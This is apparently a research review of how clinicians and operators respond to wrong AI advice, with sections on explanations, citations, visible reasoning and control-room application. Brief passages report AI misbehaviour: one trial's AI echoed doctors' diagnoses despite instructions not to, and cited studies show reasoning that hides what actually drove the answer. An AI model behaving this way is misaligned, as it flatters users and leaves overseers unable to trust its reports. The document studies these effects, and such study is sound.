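Asking a second model may be a better check than asking the same model again. In Tan and colleagues' tests, one model made the same mistake every time on some questions, and a larger model from another company consistently made that mistake on only 9.6% of them. The advantage would shrink if both models read the same outdated procedure. Whether the second answer comes from the same model or a different one, agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right, and an operator who treats it as confirmation may check the instruments less carefully than after a single answer.

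## Trials in which clinicians received wrong advice

Most of the controlled trials in which people work with answers that are sometimes wrong have involved doctors.

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which people took the advice, counting only cases where they were first wrong and the advice was right. The resistance rate is the share in which they kept their own answer, counting only cases where they were first right and the advice was wrong. Someone who follows all advice has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero. Researchers can calculate these rates only if they know what each person thought before seeing the advice. Most trials of language models have compared groups of doctors instead, so their results need more interpretation.

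### GPT-4 without planted errors

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. For each case, all the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed next steps. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in marked the whole answer, so the score reflects reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

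Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and its estimated advantage over doctors without AI was 16 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

The doctors given access to GPT-4 may have ignored good advice, or they may never have received it. The researchers had refined their own prompt and gave the model the full case with every question, whereas the doctors decided for themselves what to ask. The trial took place in late 2023 with a model that is now old. Nobody planted errors in the model's answers, so the trial provides little evidence of how doctors respond to wrong advice.

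### Errors planted in half the cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which Qazi and colleagues planted errors in advice given to doctors in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. They had 75 minutes for six written cases. For each case they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, conventional references, or both.

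According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), both groups worked on the same six cases in random order. One group received ChatGPT's recommendations without deliberate errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. They meant the errors to be subtle but serious, and detectable by a trained doctor.

| Average over all six cases | No planted errors | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
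|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | -14.0 points (-19.7 to -8.3) |
| Top diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | -18.3 points (-26.6 to -10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because three of the six cases in the second group came with sound advice. If doctors in that group did as well as the first group on those three cases, the loss on the flawed cases would be twice the average. The adjusted loss of 18.3 points in top diagnoses would become about 37 points. The raw percentages would give a smaller loss of about 29 points, with doctors choosing the wrong diagnosis in about 38% of the flawed cases, compared with 9.5% in the group without planted errors.

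The doubling is an inference, since the trial's abstract does not report results for flawed and sound cases separately. The spread of the scores supports it. The standard deviation was 30.5 points in the group with planted errors and 19.7 in the other, as one would expect if some cases went badly wrong and others were unaffected. But a doctor who noticed one planted error might have distrusted sound advice in the next case. Scores on the sound cases would then have fallen too, and the loss on the flawed ones would be less than double.

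Some doctors may never have seen the errors, because only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If those who did not consult it lost no points, the adjusted loss on flawed cases among those who did would be about 52 points.

The difference between the average effect and the effect in flawed cases matters in a risk model, because the model multiplies the chance that an answer is wrong by the harm a wrong answer does. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, an analyst who used the average of 18.3 points as the effect of a wrong answer would add 0.9 percentage points to the error probability, instead of the 1.8 points given by the figure for flawed cases.

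The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether an assistant whose advice is half wrong is worse than no assistant. It also didn't include untrained doctors, whose performance might have dropped more. It does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect doctors from errors they should have been able to detect.

### Warning cues as a remedy

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, then tested a way to reduce the harm. They gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again planting serious errors in three. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

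The group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The doctors saw all the cues together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. It also had no group with error-free advice, so the share of the original loss that the cues recovered is unknown. The researchers have promised to release the data when a journal publishes the study, which should make it possible to compare flawed and sound cases.

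The traffic light, which in effect warns of wrong answers, would probably work less well in ordinary use than in the trial, partly because wrong answers would be rarer. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark a wrong answer, but if 5% are wrong, only 30% do.

Planted errors are also unusually easy for other models to catch. The researchers had to insert them because ChatGPT had not made them, and a different model would probably not make them either. Other models would not flag real errors that they share with ChatGPT, such as those from an outdated document.

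### An assistant's own errors in live consultations

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied mistakes that an assistant made on its own, rather than errors inserted by researchers. Thirteen family doctors in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose replies GPT-4o generated. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, the assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. In the other 120, it still produced diagnoses, but the doctor couldn't see them.

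Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. The correct diagnosis was among them in 75% of consultations with visible advice and 65% of those without. After adjustment, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer. One of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations with visible advice, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of them (57%). Much of that agreement would have occurred without the advice. When the wrong suggestion was hidden from the doctor, the first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), presumably because the same misleading symptoms had led the doctor and the model to the same mistake. After adjustment, seeing the wrong suggestion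 raised agreement by 17 percentage points (confidence interval -2.7 to 36.8), so the effect could be large or absent.

Right suggestions influenced the doctors about as much as wrong ones. Assuming the leading suggestion was right in all the remaining consultations, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 73 of 89 (82%) when it was visible and 47 of 73 (64%) when it was hidden. That is a difference of about 18 percentage points, compared with about 17 for wrong suggestions. With so few cases, the two effects could differ, but there is no sign that the doctors could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

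The assistant seemed to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to do harm in the easiest quarter, where accuracy fell by 8. Cusacovich and colleagues rightly treat this result as exploratory, because they defined easy cases as those that the unassisted doctors in the same experiment had usually got right. Some of those doctors will have been lucky, which makes the assisted doctors look worse by comparison.

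### Whether the person or the AI answers first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who consulted an AI before forming their own opinion with doctors who consulted it afterwards. The trial involved 70 US doctors and used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues. A customised version of GPT-4 produced its own analysis and could then list where that analysis matched the doctor's and where it differed. Average scores were 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when the doctor did, compared with 75% for the doctors' answers before they used the AI.

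The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance. However, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that most closely reflect what would happen to a patient.

These gains were much larger than the two points in Goh and colleagues' trial, although the model alone scored about the same in both. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design, which included having doctors paste in the whole case, so they were more likely to see the good answers GPT-4 could give. This suggests that at least some of the gap between the doctors and the model in the earlier trial came from how the doctors asked, not from doctors rejecting the model's answers.

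Among doctors who answered before consulting the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the consultation and fell in 12 (about 8% of cases). Subtracting this 8% from 100% does not give the rate at which doctors resisted wrong advice, because the researchers counted all cases, not only those where the doctor was right and the advice wrong. A doctor can also lose points by misreading good advice.

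Doctors who answered first in this trial formed their opinions without the AI's influence, but the AI then saw those opinions before giving its own. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. The AI did this despite instructions to disregard the doctor's opinion. An operator who wants an independent check should therefore decide first but give the assistant only the evidence, such as the instrument readings.

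### Discrete aids and figures that cannot be ranked

Experiments with discrete aids have produced both more and less alarming results. Sánchez reviews a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which a simulated AI gave 40 suggestions, 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

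In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range found in earlier medical studies. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

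Numerical estimates also let researchers measure partial reliance. The weight of advice is

(final estimate - first estimate) / (advice - first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. The measure would also suit a control-room question with a numerical answer, such as the size of a leak, but not a choice between isolating generator A and isolating generator B, because that choice has no intermediate answer.

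It would be wrong to conclude that pathologists are ten times as resistant as radiologists, or that written advice is more dangerous than a score. The researchers counted different things:

| Task | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases in Pakistan | Adjusted loss of score over all cases when half the advice was wrong | 14.0 points |
| Simulated consultations | Doctor's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion | 57% when visible, 40% when hidden |
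| Written cases, doctor first | Score for diagnosis and next steps fell after the doctor saw the advice | 8% of cases |
| Mammograms | Accuracy of the least experienced readers | 79.7% with right advice, 19.8% with wrong advice |
| Tumour cell estimates | Wrong advice overturned a right first estimate | about 7% |

The same response to wrong advice can produce very different figures, depending on the measure used and how often the advice is wrong. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time on their own, and wrong advice makes them abandon half of their right answers without correcting any wrong ones. Their resistance rate is 50%, and their accuracy on cases with wrong advice is 35%. Wrong advice overturns a right answer in 3.5% of all cases if one in ten of the assistant's answers is wrong, and in 17.5% if half are wrong, as in the Pakistani trials.

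The tasks also differed in difficulty, and the errors differed in quality. To find out whether free text misleads people more than a score does, researchers would have to present the same wrong advice in both forms to similar people. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* makes a related comparison between different formats of written answer.

### Overriding right advice

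Clinicians can also err by rejecting correct advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, an October 2026 study of a discrete aid, recorded clinicians' diagnoses before and after they saw the aid's. Their initial diagnosis differed from the aid's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the aid's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right in 96% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 32%.

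These counts allow estimates of both rates. The clinicians accepted correct advice 379 times after first being wrong. The adoption rate was at least 84%, which assumes the AI was right in all 71 cases where they rejected its diagnosis and ended up wrong. The resistance rate was about 70%, but this is based on fewer than 50 cases. This combination suited the task because the AI was usually right when it disagreed with the clinicians.

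More experienced clinicians appear less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an August 2026 study by Song and colleagues, in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest images with help from language models. Readers with greater expertise had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. But in the ear study, professors rejected 34% of the diagnoses they had initially disagreed with, compared with 20% for junior residents, and were wrong in more than half of those rejections. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors disregarded correct indications from an AI in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust it.

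As an assistant improves, there are fewer wrong answers to follow and more right ones to override. Suppose operators follow half of the wrong answers and correct the rest, but also replace 10% of the right answers with wrong ones. These are the expected errors per 100 questions:

| Assistant's accuracy | From following wrong advice | From overriding right advice | Total | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
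| 60% | 20.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 40 |
| 83% | 8.5 | 8.3 | 16.8 | 17 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 9.5 | 12.0 | 5 |

With the weakest assistant, the operators' judgement prevents many errors. At 83% accuracy, their judgement makes almost no difference, and at 95% it more than doubles the number of errors. The calculation assumes that operators behave the same way with every assistant, but real operators would probably override a better one less often.

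Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard published cases. Human doctors correctly diagnosed 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

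The comparison favours the system somewhat, because the doctors were generalists and a hospital would normally send such hard cases to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. The results also compare the system with doctors, rather than comparing doctors who had its advice with doctors who did not. A planned hospital study in Boston will examine how the system performs alongside clinicians, according to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026).

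Some writers already argue that people should play a smaller role. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on one such essay, published in the medical journal JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a person improved results when people were better than the AI but lowered them when the AI was better. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of the four have business interests in medical AI.

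Their argument is strongest for tasks where the AI is better on every important kind of case. An assistant with a high average accuracy can still be usually wrong on one kind of case, such as a disguised tube rupture, and a crew that never overrode it would act on those wrong answers. But a crew with unlimited freedom to override can also introduce errors. In the earlier example of an assistant that is right 94% of the time, a crew that caught five of every six wrong answers cut the error rate from 6% to 1%. If the crew also replaced 5% of the right answers with wrong ones, the error rate would rise back to 5.7%. A safety case for human oversight therefore needs evidence about how often crews accept wrong answers and how often they override right ones.

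### What written cases and planted errors can measure

Planting errors is an efficient way to learn whether wrong advice causes wrong decisions. In the 2025 Pakistani trial, 22 doctors had three flawed recommendations each, which gave researchers up to 66 chances to observe the response. If researchers instead relied on the unplanted errors of an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, they would need 1,320 cases to get as many. They would also have trouble separating the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case, as Cusacovich and colleagues' hidden suggestions show.

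Trust ratings would also be a poor substitute for measuring whether clinicians accept wrong advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

The rates from these trials probably don't carry over to ordinary work. Clinicians who notice several wrong answers in an hour will probably check the rest more carefully, so the trials may underestimate how often clinicians follow wrong advice. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than the assistant's own, which could bias the estimate in either direction. The assistant's own errors also tend to occur in difficult cases, where the clinician might have failed without any advice.

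A written case also supplies the relevant facts and ends when the doctor submits an answer. In practice, clinicians have to find the facts, and can change their minds when a test comes back or a colleague objects. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. In ATHEANA's terms, written cases come closest to measuring the probability of an unsafe act in a given context. The probability of a human failure event also depends on whether anyone notices the mistake in time, which an experiment that stops at the diagnosis can't measure.

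## Whether explanations, visible reasoning and citations make wrong advice more persuasive

Assistants usually explain their answers, and may also cite documents or include visible reasoning, which is step-by-step text that a model presents as its route to the answer. If the answer is wrong, these additions could give operators something to check, such as a stated reading that doesn't match the instrument. They could also make the wrong answer more persuasive.

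Explanations, visible reasoning and citations may help people check an assistant's answers, but they may also make both right and wrong answers seem more credible. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers have to measure responses to right and wrong answers separately. People who check should follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, while people who only find the answers more credible should follow more of both. Average accuracy can't show the difference because, if an assistant is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will probably raise their accuracy, even if they check nothing.

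### Explanations and sources tested separately

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test. They asked 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant answered every question and was right half the time. Participants saw its answer alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

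| What came with the answer | Agreed when the answer was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, participants agreed with the wrong ones more often than the right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, which suggests that they made answers more credible whether or not they were correct. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which suggests that participants checked them. But the sources were real and mostly accurate even when the answer was wrong, so a reader who opened one could find evidence against the answer. If an assistant relied on an outdated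 procedure, it would cite that procedure, and a reader who checked it would find support for the wrong answer.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came without sources, 65% of people said they would ask one if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% if it had one. In a control room, asking fewer questions could do more harm than the roughly five-point rise in agreement, because further questions might prompt the crew to check the instruments again.

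Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it did not. Part of that gap may reflect the particular questions, since the contradictions arose by chance.

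Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source chose the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they did not.

Checking may be even rarer in everyday use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that only 1% of visits to pages with Google's AI summaries led to a click on a cited source. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users of several assistants clicked on references at most about 12% of the time. Operators have more at stake than people searching the web, but they may have less time to check sources.

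### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how physicians judge citations. Forty-six physicians who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw an assistant's choice with extracts from the documents it cited, judged whether each extract supported that choice, and then kept or changed their own answer. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

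Because the physicians answered first, the researchers could calculate both adoption and resistance rates. In 171 decisions the physician was first wrong and the assistant right, and the physician took the advice in 110 of them, an adoption rate of 64.3%. In 48 decisions the physician was first right and the assistant wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31, a resistance rate of 64.6%. Both rates differed greatly according to whether the physician thought that any citation supported the assistant's answer:

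| | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resistance rate | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 decisions and kept it in the other 8, a resistance rate of 34.8%. Because there were so few decisions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%, and one different decision would have changed the rate by more than four percentage points.

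The researchers measured perceived support but did not randomise it, so the table doesn't prove that citations lowered resistance. Differences in confidence could produce this pattern even if the citations had no effect, because a physician who was unsure of a right answer might have found both the wrong answer and its citation convincing, while a confident one would have rejected both. Also, no group saw the assistant's answers without citations. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but they also write that displaying citations made wrong answers look grounded, which is a stronger claim than their design supports.

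In 219 decisions, either the physician or the assistant was right at first, but not both. Among these, a citation seemed to support 71% of the assistant's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones, so the citations failed as a check on nearly half of the wrong answers. When a citation seemed supportive, physicians followed the answer 77% of the time if it was right and 65% of the time if it was wrong, so they had little further ability to tell the two apart. The researchers suggest that physicians were misled by extracts that concerned the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question.

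Relying on answers that seemed supported was still sensible on average. In the 144 of these decisions where the assistant's answer seemed supported, physicians ended up right 101 times. They would have been right 121 times if they had always followed the assistant.

The experiment probably made checking easier than it would be at work. Software highlighted the relevant sentences, and physicians had to rate every extract before they could continue. The researchers also left out more than half of the original questions because the assistant had not found enough relevant material for them.

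Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them chosen at random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, though they may have checked because they were already suspicious. These results are evidence that citations add credibility even when people don't read them, but the researchers measured stated trust, not decisions.

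### Visible reasoning and ranked lists

The evidence on visible reasoning is more favourable, but weaker than it first appears. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases, each from a short description and one or two scans. A control group had no AI. The other three groups each saw GPT-4's answer in one format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

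| What radiologists saw | Gain over control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 5.0 (-1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 25-31% |
| Ranked list | 2.5 (-4.0 to 9.0) | 65% for first place, 80% for the whole list | 63-80% |
| Visible reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis about as often with reasoning as with a bare answer. The advantage of reasoning over the bare answer seems to have come from GPT-4 being right on one more case when it wrote out its reasoning, and from radiologists following its right diagnoses somewhat more often (91-94% of the time, compared with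 81-90%).

These acceptance rates also come from only four wrong diagnoses with reasoning, five with a bare answer and seven with a list. The radiologists gave no initial diagnosis, so some would have made the same mistake without the advice. Spitzer and colleagues also looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 94% with reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the bare answer, and reasoning had no significant advantage. With scores that high, the model was probably right on most of those cases, so the comparison is weak evidence about wrong advice. A separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness did favour reasoning.

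Faulty explanations did not seem to make the radiologists more likely to reject a wrong diagnosis. When the first diagnosis on the ranked list was wrong, they gave it as their answer 80% of the time if its explanation was also wrong and 63% of the time if the explanation was right. The researchers suspect that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering anything else. But in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list.

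*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two older experiments with physicians that also give little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard. Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not remove the harm from systematically biased advice. Umerenkov and colleagues found that written explanations made physicians agree more with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

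In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested 125 high-school graduates who could not easily check the answers they were given. Each participant saw eight answers to very hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. When people saw only the answer, they accepted 54.2% of wrong answers and 60.4% of right ones. These rates were 54.0% and 75.0% with the model's full reasoning, 58.0% and 74.0% with an explanation arguing that the answer was right, and 46.9% and 67.7% with arguments both for and against it.

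The abstract of that study states that reasoning made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, but these figures show a rise only for right answers. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the difference between 46.9% and 58.0% could be due to chance. Arguments against the answer look promising, and they may explain why this format did well when the radiologists' ranked list did badly, since the list offered alternatives but gave only reasons in favour of each.

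How clear the reasoning seemed also influenced people. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the reasoning helpful, but only 36% when they found it unhelpful. They judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). Confusing reasoning may have been a useful warning, because the model was more often wrong when its reasoning was hard to follow. An assistant that tidied up its reasoning for the operator could remove that warning.

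### Length, confident wording and disclaimers

Longer answers can raise people's confidence without helping them judge whether the answers are right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Most lacked the knowledge to answer the questions themselves. In the second of two experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded.

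People were most confident in answers with long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, less confident in those with short explanations of 24 to 34 words, and least confident in those with only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure". But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the brief statements. The models' own probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about errors that the models' ordinary explanations did not convey.

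Wording conveyed some of the model's uncertainty, and participants were much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". To simulate an assistant that hedges when it should, the researchers then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the probability the model gave its answer. With these responses, participants were better at judging which of the model's answers were right, but their own answers were no more accurate. Recognising a doubtful answer is useful only if the person has another way to find the right one, and these participants lacked the instruments and written procedure that a crew can check.

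Confident wording can also discourage checking. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI judgement about a moral situation, with reasoning that often contained a planted flaw. Compared with neutral wording, words such as "definitely" and "obvious" cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 40%. The confident wording did not make readers agree more with the judgement or report more trust.

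An early comparison of remedies had mixed results. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two logic questions from a law-school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count. After answering alone, people received right or wrong advice from GPT-4o. One group got the plain advice, and the others got one of three changes:

- a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information
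- red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability
- an argument that left out the final answer, so that readers had to work it out

On the logic questions, highlighting and the missing answer made people better at resisting wrong advice but tended to make them follow less of the right advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the two, and with p = 0.04 and no correction for testing several remedies, that result could easily be a fluke. None of the changes improved the ratio on the jars. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears on every answer, much as operators learn to ignore frequent false alarms. A warning that varies with the answer, like the traffic lights in the second Pakistani trial, might stay effective for longer.

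### Whether visible reasoning shows how the model reached its answer

Many readers assume that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. When Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, nine believed that its responses explained, at least partly accurately, how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew more about language models rejected this idea.

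Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. One test is to remove steps and see whether the answer changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a small experiment in which Afolabi and colleagues did this with multiple-choice medical questions. Removing a single step changed the answer for only about 10% of steps, and did as much good as harm. The other 90% may still have been useful, because if two steps support the same conclusion, removing either one may change nothing.

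Another test adds a hint, such as a statement that a professor favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer but its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the researchers count the reasoning as unfaithful. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which models did this, and others in which reordering the options changed the answer but the reasoning gave some other justification. It also reports cases in which the written steps contained a mistake that the model silently corrected before answering. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, since the written steps may still have helped to produce the answer.

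*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on clinical decisions and found that the reasoning behind correct answers was often less faithful than the reasoning behind incorrect ones. Users may not see the original reasoning, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries of it instead, according to Palod and colleagues.

Faithfulness matters less if the operator can check the argument directly. If an assistant says that generator B is leaking because its level is rising with the feedwater shut off, the crew can check the level and the valves, and the argument is equally good however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more when the crew can't check the steps and treats their presence as a sign that the model was careful, because unfaithful reasoning may look just as careful as faithful reasoning.

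### How easily the reader can check

The two hypotheses seem to hold under different conditions. Explanations mostly added credibility when people had neither the knowledge nor the evidence to test them, as with the hard factual questions. They were more useful when the mistake was visible on the page, as in the explanation about Brazil, or when people could click through to an accurate source. The radiologists had expertise and the scans, and visible reasoning did not noticeably increase their acceptance of wrong diagnoses. Nobody has varied the ease of checking while keeping the task and the people the same, so this pattern could have other causes.

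In a control room, how easily the crew can check an explanation would depend on what it refers to. Suppose generator A has ruptured and the assistant names B. If its explanation is that the radiation monitor on B's steam line reads high, the crew can disprove this in seconds. If its explanation is that the fall in pressure is typical of a leak in B, the crew has no single reading to compare it with. Designers could have the assistant name the instrument readings that would count against its answer.

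Users' preferences are a poor basis for choosing how to display a model's reasoning. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, sometimes with one planted error. People preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. With the preferred formats, they also more often reported errors in correct reasoning, and they had high trust in the reasoning but little willingness to check it.

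Asking the assistant for more detail is not an independent check either. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 77 people doing tasks with an assistant that gave planted misinformation. Some of the people who relied on it most hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the false information. People who relied on it less tended to read the task carefully first and to edit what they copied.

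Omitted steps are the hardest errors to find by reading. In Park and colleagues' experiment on moral judgements, people reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with a fabrication and 39% of those with an omission. They also reported an error in 15.5% of explanations that had no flaw. The sensitivity measure used for alarms, d', was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for fabrications and 0.7 for omissions. The experiment explicitly asked people whether the reasoning contained an error, so a busy, unprompted operator would probably notice fewer.

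## When the assistant agrees with a mistaken diagnosis

An assistant can contribute to an accident even when the operator makes the first mistake. If an operator proposes a wrong diagnosis and the assistant agrees, the operator may stop looking for the right one. The risk is greatest during fixation, when an operator holds to a first diagnosis despite evidence against it.

### Fixation and the colleague who challenges it

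At Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through the stuck relief valve for about two hours and twenty minutes. The crew saw high temperatures in the pipe leading away from the valve but attributed them to a slight leak that predated the accident. A supervisor who arrived for the next shift suspected the valve and had a backup valve shut. The supervisor saw the same instruments as the crew but had not spent two hours acting on the belief that the system held too much water.

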